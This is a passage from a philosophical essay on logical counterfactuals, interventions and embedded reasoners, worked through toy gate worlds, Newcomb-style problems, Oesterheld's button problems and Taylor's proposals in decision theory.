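The 1 in m comes from a real gate, unlike the constant 1 in the playback world. So whether c depends on b varies with when we intervene.

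| Change | Value of c from step 6 onwards |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Set b to 0 at step 0 | 0 |
| Set b to 0 at step 5 | 1 |
| Hold b at 0 for the whole run | 0 |
| Set m to 0 at step 5 | 0 |
| Suppose that AND(1,1) is 0 | 0 |

In the three original toy worlds, overriding b once eventually had the same effect on c as holding b at 0. Here the effects differ if the override comes after the recording, because holding b at 0 also changes what the gate received.

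Under the logical supposition, both m and c stay at 0 throughout. The result is the same for step 1,000, when the gate has long been off, as for step 2. The supposition shows that the history depends on AND(1,1), but it doesn't show when the world computed AND(1,1).

Most people would say that the gate computed the conjunction in the first step and that the world has only replayed the result since. The late override of b supports this view. Chalmers similarly argues that a wind-up toy or a videotape that went through the same sequence of states as his life would not be a cognitive system, because cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way.

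A recording's origin matters if we want to know what else depends on the computation. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a scribe who watches a calculator in Paris and writes down its output. If the calculator had shown a different number, she would have written that number instead, so they say that her note depends on the calculator's function. The note doesn't have to calculate anything for this to hold. They treat causal dependence of this kind as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

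If the predictor in Newcomb's problem wrote her note by running the agent's code yesterday, the note is a recording too. Functional and causal decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should treat the note as depending on its choice, but both could agree that the note is not running the agent's code.

A recording of the whole table is harder to classify. Suppose the gate runs on all four pairs of inputs, stores the results 0, 0, 0, 1, and switches off. From then on, c takes the stored result for the current values of a and b. Interventions now give the right answer at any time, and supposing that AND(1,1) is 0 changes the last entry and therefore c. If someone had filled in the same four entries by tossing coins, the interventions would give the same results, but c would not depend on AND(1,1) under our procedure.

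Chalmers discusses a giant lookup table with an output for every possible series of inputs. Such a table may implement every automaton with the right behaviour under his account of simple automata with inputs and outputs. He says this is slightly unclear, because any real table is finite and would eventually run out of entries, but he asks whether a human being with a finite lifetime has the same problem. He finds it troubling that even an infinite table might be as conscious as a person.

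Lookup tables are much less of a worry for conjunction than for long multiplication. A conjunction gate produces its answer in one step, so the table leaves out no intermediate work, and the coin-tossed table seems as good a conjunction gate as any other. A table of finished answers lacks the partial products and carries of long multiplication, so whether it runs the same program depends on how much of that intermediate work has to match.

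### Two gates with the same inputs

The fourth world has two gates that are far apart. The first sets c to AND(a, b). The second sets d to AND(e, f). All four inputs are 1. The gates have separate input cells because changing a shared input would affect both gates through the wiring.

If we set b to 0, c becomes 0 and d stays at 1. Overriding c or breaking the first gate doesn't affect d either. But if AND(1,1) were 0, both c and d would be 0.

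Functional decision theory needs this joint change. Levinstein and Soares attribute the change to logic, not causation, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Yudkowsky and Soares use the distinction between types (general kinds) and tokens (instances of a kind) to contrast it with an override. Overriding c changes one token, whereas supposing that AND(1,1) is 0 changes the type.

The intervention fits ordinary usage better when we ask what a particular gate does. People expect that breaking one calculator won't affect another, and whether the second gate computes a conjunction shouldn't depend on the condition of the first.

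Treating the gates as unrelated can lead to wrong predictions. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* describes a thought experiment in which Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers independently build calculators and enter the same problem, 758439 × 990452. Someone who hasn't worked out the product might assign a probability of one half to each machine showing an even third digit. If they know that both machines multiply correctly and learn that the Chinese machine's digit is odd, their probability that the Mayan machine's digit is even should drop to almost zero. But a causal graph has no arrow between the machines, so it leaves that probability at one half.

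We can fix this by adding a variable for the product, as timeless decision theory does for the agent's algorithm. The displays still need their own variables, because one machine might have a faulty carry mechanism. A variable for AND(1,1) would help in the same way if we did not know its value. But we do know it, so when we see c turn to 1, we learn that the first gate works but nothing new about the second. An agent that has not yet chosen is still uncertain about its own output, which is why the joint change matters in the prisoner's dilemma with a twin.

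*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that there is no fact about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. One of its examples is a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The calculator computes a different function if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function in another notation if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers.

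Suppose the second gate also computes AND(1,1) and then inverts the result, so that d is 0. If AND(1,1) were 0, c would change from 1 to 0 and d from 0 to 1. Both cells would change whichever notation we chose, so this kind of ambiguity doesn't matter if we only want to know what depends on what. But we assumed that the second gate computes AND first. If it produced the same outputs in another way, we would again need a standard for when two computations are the same.

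The following table lists the verdicts for all four worlds.

| World | Interventions | If AND(1,1) were 0 | Closer to ordinary usage | More useful for predicting or choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded gate | c is 1 for all inputs | c would stay at 0 | Interventions, for the device as a whole | Interventions for the effect of new inputs, logical for a choice by the guarded routine |
| Smaller value | All four rows match AND | Depends on whether the two rules are one computation | Interventions | Interventions for the effect of new inputs, unsettled for choosing |
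| Recording | c depends on b only until the gate switches off | c would stay at 0 | Interventions after the recording | Interventions for the effect of new inputs, logical for choosing if we accept functional decision theory |
| Two gates | Only the gate we change is affected | c and d would both stay at 0 | Interventions | Logical for predicting an unknown result, disputed for choosing |

### Changing the routine instead of logic

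In a review of functional decision theory, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose something mathematically false. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option, which is an ordinary possibility because such agents could exist.

We can do the same for gates. Suppose the world program defines AND in a single routine, which every gate calls. We can edit the routine so that it returns 0 for the inputs 1 and 1. The edited program contains no contradiction. It gives every result we got by supposing that AND(1,1) is 0, because editing the routine has the same effect as replacing the result of every call.

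So in these worlds, an intervention on the program's text can give the same verdict as a logical counterfactual, but only if the gates share a routine. If each gate has its own copy of the code, the history stays the same, but editing one copy no longer affects the other gate. To reproduce the logical verdict, we have to edit both copies, which means we have already decided that they are the same computation. Schwarz's suggestion has the same problem when a predictor has a separate model of the agent, as Yudkowsky and Soares found when they considered supposing a different decision function.

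## Which counterfactuals an embedded reasoner can use

So far we have looked at the toy worlds from outside, with the whole program available and as much time as we needed. An embedded reasoner has to evaluate counterfactuals using a small part of the world's own machinery, and many of the counterfactuals it needs are about that part.

### Writing down a world and running it

An embedded reasoner can at least write down a world program that includes itself. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) derives this from the recursion theorem, which implies that some programs print their own complete description whatever their input. A deterministic system that can run any computation can therefore contain a complete theory of itself. But the paper also warns against confusing determinism with predictability, and a system that contains such a theory may not be able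 to run it fast enough to be useful.

A short program can generate a huge world, although the world's states still take up space when the program runs. One motivation for infra-Bayesian hypotheses is that a reasoner cannot hold a full description of something larger than itself. A reasoner usually cannot hold a full description of the world's current state, but it can sometimes hold the program that generates that state.

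Simulating the whole world would also take the reasoner too long. Suppose a world has a billion cells, the reasoner occupies a million of them, and each of those can update one simulated cell per step. Simulating one step of the world then takes 1,000 steps, so by the time the reasoner has simulated the next 100 steps, 100,000 have passed. Regular patterns sometimes allow shortcuts, but the reasoner can't count on them.

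The problem is worse if the simulated world includes the reasoner. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) distinguishes simulation "from without", in which the computer's internal state is decoupled from the world it simulates, from simulation "from within", in which the simulated world contains the computer. The simulated computer must then simulate the world, including itself, and so on forever, so a program that waits for a complete run of itself before answering will never answer.

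An embedded reasoner can sometimes use interventions to avoid endlessly nested simulations of itself. If it overrides its own output at every step of the rerun, it doesn't have to simulate the thinking that would have produced that output. It can then simulate the world from the outside, with a list of chosen actions in place of itself. But the endless nesting returns if the world also contains a predictor that simulates the reasoner.

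### Smaller reruns

Most questions about what a particular device computes don't require rerunning the whole world. In the Game of Life, influence travels at most one cell per step, so a cell's state ten steps from now depends only on the current states of the 21 × 21 square of cells centered on it. Working it out takes 1,330 cell updates, however large the grid is. For a hundred steps, it takes about 1.3 million. A row of the table for c in the gate world takes one update.

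An embedded reasoner still needs the contents of the square to do a local rerun, but it may have observed only some of them. It can try several possibilities for the rest and trust the answer if it is the same for all of them.

For longer periods, the reasoner can run a simpler model, for example one that describes a calculator in terms of digits and carries instead of atoms. This works if the simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. The reasoner can't check this for every intervention without doing the reruns it was trying to avoid, so it has to test a sample of them. If small differences grow quickly, the simple model may show only what typically happens.

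The simple model also depends on an implementation map, because someone has to decide which groups of atoms represent which digits. This looks circular when the device is the reasoner itself.

### Searching for oneself

To find out what would happen if it gave a different answer, the reasoner can override the cells that hold its answer, but it has to find them first. By Chalmers's criterion, a region runs the reasoner's code only if it would also have made the right transitions from states it was never in. So the reasoner seems to need counterfactuals just to find the cells it would override.

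However, these are different counterfactuals. To test a candidate region, the reasoner overrides the cells in that region, which it can do without knowing whether the region is its own. It avoids the circle if it first tests possible implementation maps by intervention, and then chooses an answer by asking what would follow from a different one.

The reasoner doesn't need to predict its own answer during the search, because the mirroring condition compares one step of the world with one step of the code. The number of tests can also be manageable. In a circuit of a million two-input gates, each gate has only four combinations of inputs, so four million local tests are enough, even though the circuit has far too many total states to check. This works if the map gives each gate its own region, as Chalmers requires, and if it follows from the world's rule that nothing else affects the gate.

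Finding a map to test is harder. There are nearly 10⁶⁰ ways to assign the 20 cells of a small computation to different cells in a world of 1,000. If the reasoner knows how the 20 cells are arranged but not where they are, at most 1,000 maps remain. It can also discard any map under which the region received inputs that the reasoner doesn't remember.

The search may also find too many maps. We saw that a suitable recoding turns the playback world into a gate world, because the map itself does the computation. Preferring simple maps may not rule out such a map, even if it contains a million lines of code. The reasoner already has its own code, so it can describe the map briefly as "run this code and report the result."

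We can exclude that map by allowing each part of a map to read only a few cells, but this again assumes we know which variables are the real cells. A search over maps removes the circularity, but it relies on the text of the world program. A reasoner may therefore locate itself in one program but not in another with the same history.

### Two button problems

The outcome of this search can change what the reasoner should do. Caspar Oesterheld (2017) argued in *Naturalized induction* that both standard decision theories depend on it. Causal decision theory compares the effects of possible actions, while evidential decision theory picks the action that would be the best news about the world. Both require probabilities for possible worlds given the reasoner's observations, so using either one requires working out which worlds contain the reasoner making those observations.

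Suppose there are five equally likely worlds. Two contain no agents, and another contains no agent with the reasoner's observations. The reasoner therefore assigns a probability of one half to each of the other two. If the agents in those two worlds take different actions, an evidential reasoner takes the action taken in the better world. The example seems straightforward only because it stipulates where the agents are.

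Oesterheld's first problem is One Button Per Agent. Two similar agents with the same goals sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Pressing the first agent's button adds 1 to the amount of good in the world, and pressing the second agent's button subtracts 50. You know that the first agent is an instance of you. If the second is too, you shouldn't press, because the total would be −49. If the second isn't, you should press under causal decision theory, but not under evidential decision theory if the two agents' choices are strongly correlated.

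In One Button Per World, the two agents live in different possible worlds, only one of which is actual. If both agents are instances of you and the worlds are equally likely, pressing has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5. If the agent in the second world isn't you, your existence rules that world out, and pressing has a value of 1. Here the recommendations of both theories depend on whether the second agent counts as you.

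Oesterheld doubts that there is an objective answer, because he sees no way to test whether a physical process runs a given algorithm. He considers saying that a process runs a program to the extent that their outputs correlate. But two methods of sorting a list can work quite differently and still always give the same output, so matching outputs doesn't seem enough if it matters what it is like to be a process.

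His alternative avoids the search by adding to every possible world a fictional, non-physical copy of the reasoner, which he calls a logical zombie. The reasoner pretends to be that copy, so it never has to decide whether a world contains it. It affects the real world through correlations between the copy's choice and what happens. The drawback is that the reasoner never rules out a world for not containing it. In One Button Per World, it refuses to press even if the second world very obviously contains no implementation of it. The approach also inherits the five-and-ten problem. Causal decision theory can't use this approach, because a fictional copy has no physical effects and all its actions would look equally good.

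In the comments on *Naturalized induction*, one reader pointed out that updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its whole policy in advance, had already avoided locating the agent in this way. Another objected that if there is no fact about whether an algorithm exists in the world, there is no objectively correct decision theory. Oesterheld agreed that some relativism follows, but thought that decision theories might be like priors or axioms, which we can't justify from anything more basic. Someone who accepts Chalmers's criterion has less reason to accept this relativism, since the criterion allows tests once we fix the variables.

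### When the reasoner knows its own answer

A logical counterfactual about the reasoner's code changes every copy of that code at once. But if we express the counterfactual as a conditional probability or look for a proof of what would follow from it, it works only while the reasoner doesn't know what its code returns.

Jessica Taylor, who has worked on agent foundations, described how conditionals like "if I take this action, I will get that result" stop being informative. While a reasoner is undecided, these conditionals can be informative for several actions. With more time or a faster computer, it can work out which action its code returns, and the conditionals about all the other actions are then trivially true.

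Knowing too early what it will do can also distort an agent's choice, as the spurious proof did in the five-and-ten problem. Some proposed agents prevent this by "playing chicken", which means that if they ever prove they will take an action, they immediately take a different one. As long as their reasoning is sound, they can never find such a proof. This rule keeps an agent from knowing its own choice in advance, but it can't stop a more powerful reasoner from predicting that choice.

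A reasoner can use probabilities to predict its own actions without being certain of them. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict their own actions as well as their observations. This connects their beliefs about themselves to their beliefs about the world, so an agent can treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar agent will cooperate. It therefore cooperates when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an identical twin.

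As such an agent learns what it usually does, it has less and less basis for judging the alternatives. Suppose it gives 99.9 percent probability to worlds in which it goes left and 0.1 percent to worlds in which it goes right. Its estimate of what would happen if it went right comes entirely from the 0.1 percent, however strange those worlds are. The predictions of the paper's agents provably converge to the truth if the true world is among their hypotheses. But this guarantee covers only what actually happens, so the agents can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes.

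An embedded reasoner has difficulty even including the true world among its hypotheses. Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, considers all computable environments. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* explains that these can't include a world that contains AIXI, because AIXI's own behaviour isn't computable. The most direct remedy is to use one universal distribution to predict both actions and observations. People have usually assumed that this fails, but the paper notes that nobody had proved it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead uses reflective oracles, which ordinary embedded reasoners don't have. These hypothetical devices answer questions about programs that can consult the same device.

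### Leaving the answer open by decree

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses can include Knightian uncertainty about what the reasoner's code returns, whether or not the reasoner knows the answer. If the reasoner later calculates its own answer, the other answers still have well-defined consequences.

But declaring an output open isn't enough if other facts in the hypothesis imply it. Suppose the code runs two subroutines, P and Q, and returns the conjunction of their outputs. If the hypothesis includes the facts that the code works this way, that P returns 1, and that Q returns 1, then the code must return 1. To keep its output open, we have to leave out at least one of these facts.

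The counterfactual depends on what we leave out. If we leave out only the fact about P, then supposing the code returns 0 implies that P returns 0, so anything else in the world that uses P changes too. If we instead leave out the connection between the subroutines and the answer, P still returns 1 and the rest of the world stays the same. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley had to decide how far a change in arithmetic should spread, and here that decision is part of the prior.

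The calculation can also be very large. With n programs that each return 0 or 1, there are 2ⁿ computational universes, and the bridge transform ranges over all 2^(2ⁿ) sets of them. Five programs give 32 universes and about 4.3 billion sets. A reasoner's code counts as a separate program for each history it might face, so listing all the sets is infeasible for any interesting reasoner. Simple hypotheses may allow shortcuts, but Kosoy and Appel left the complexity of the bridge transform for later work.

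So declared uncertainty solves the problem of the reasoner knowing too much, but the reasoner still needs a way to choose which knowledge to set aside and enough computing power to do the calculation.

### Taylor's two alternatives

Taylor has proposed two ways to do without logical counterfactuals. Her example is a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later, it runs A on the same observations and gets X. To say that it could have taken action Y, the robot seems to need an impossible world in which A returns Y.

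According to the first proposal, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y, only the sequence of actions and observations. Before it acts, the robot is uncertain and can use ordinary conditionals to choose the action with the best guaranteed result.

Taylor's main worry was that this makes it hard to judge anyone else's decisions, because a conditional that is informative for one reasoner may be empty for another. A commenter replied that this isn't serious relativism, because the reasoner who knows more is more right. That is fair about the facts, but the better-informed reasoner still has no informative conditional to support saying that the other chose badly.

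Abram Demski raised an objection more relevant to us, that describing an agent as a function from observations to actions assumes there are facts about what it would do if it observed something else. Counterfactual support requires these facts, so a thorough nonrealist can't use Chalmers's criterion to say that the robot runs A. Someone who is a nonrealist only about a reasoner's own choices can keep the criterion, but needs a reason to treat those choices differently from the output of a gate.

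Taylor later made the idea more precise with linear logic, in which using a premise consumes it, so it can be used only once. The robot can exchange its starting position for five dollars or for ten, but not for both. It can plan either exchange, and it learns that its code returned the corresponding answer only after making one. Taylor noted that the approach fails if the code has to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the robot could then run it for that long and learn its action in advance. Real reasoners have deadlines, so the approach works for them only if running their own code takes longer than deciding.

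The second proposal, policy-dependent source code, accepts counterfactuals but lets the robot's code vary in them. If the robot had taken Y on seeing that its code was A, its code would have been some other program, B, so it would not have seen A. This involves no contradiction, because a robot with different code is possible.

But for the code to be different, the programmers would have had to write B, presumably for some reason, and tracing the causes back leads to different laws, starting conditions or random events. A world program has no random events, so we end up with another world program. Taylor came to see this as a serious difficulty, because it requires a collection of deterministic worlds instead of just one, and moved back towards nonrealism.

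Demski objected that those other worlds may be a bad guide to this one. Suppose a robot has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine worlds in which a robot with the same experience goes right. If going right yields 5 in 90 percent of these worlds and 100 in the rest, its expected value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5. The robot would then go right because of worlds that it has no reason to think it lives in. The self-predicting agents have the same problem with actions they almost never take.

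Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals are stranger still. If a robot goes right when left is obviously better, it is easier to believe that the robot isn't trying to maximize its payoff than that right is the best choice for a perfect maximizer. This is a good point about what to infer from such a choice, but it doesn't establish what payoff the robot would get by going right.

Other commenters pointed out that many programs could serve as B. Taylor agreed, but thought that in most decision problems the choice makes no difference. One suggestion was to use a copy of A with a single exception that makes it return Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as a version of the proposal. Adding the exception is also an intervention on the program's text, like editing the routine for AND, and it keeps the rest of the world close to the actual one. But every copy of A needs the edit, and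 someone who reads the code might react to the exception itself.

### Three ways to combine them

A reasoner has to find out where it is and choose what to do. It could use interventions for both, logical counterfactuals for both, or interventions to locate itself and logical counterfactuals to choose. The table compares these arrangements on One Button Per Agent, showing how much a reasoner using each would expect pressing to add, depending on what runs in the second room.

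| In the second room | Interventions for both | Logical counterfactuals for both | Interventions to locate, logical counterfactuals to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoner's own code | +1 | −49 | −49 |
| Different code that always gives the same answer | +1 | −49 if the hypothesis includes the equivalence, otherwise +1 | +1 unless the search accepts equivalent code |
| A recording that always presses | +1 | +1 | +1 |

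With interventions for both, the reasoner overrides its own answer and sees what changes. This is enough for most everyday choices, but it treats the second agent as if she would act the same whatever the reasoner's code returned. If the search has found both copies, the reasoner could override them together, but the definition of an intervention doesn't require this, and a causal decision theorist would say that it shouldn't. A joint override would also miss a predictor who has proved what the code returns without running it, because no part of her implements the code.

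A reasoner that relies on logical counterfactuals for both tasks uses the bridge transform to find where its code runs and a policy counterfactual to choose. The places where its code runs can include the predictor, but only if the hypothesis makes her prediction depend on the code's output, and some hypotheses compatible with the same history don't. The bridge transform is also little help in finding out how a machine would respond to inputs that never occur. The reasoner needs interventions for that.

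The third arrangement seems the most practical for an embedded reasoner. The search can use local tests that need little computation, and it finds the arrows from code to physical regions that functional decision theory assumes are given. The reasoner then sets the output where those arrows start and runs a simplified model of what follows. It can do this even if it knows its actual answer, as long as it doesn't use that knowledge anywhere else in the calculation.

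Its weakness is that something can depend on a program's output without running the program. The search finds regions that run the code, so it leaves out a predictor's written note and her proof. It can also miss an agent who reaches the same answers by another method. In the second row of the table, the reasoner would press, expecting to gain 1, but the other agent would press too and the total would fall by 49.

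No general procedure can recognise every program that always gives the same answers, so the search cannot use that as its test. If it instead accepts any region whose output has matched so far, the recording may count as well. The reasoner would then expect a net loss of 49 from pressing its button and would not press it, although the recording presses the other button anyway.
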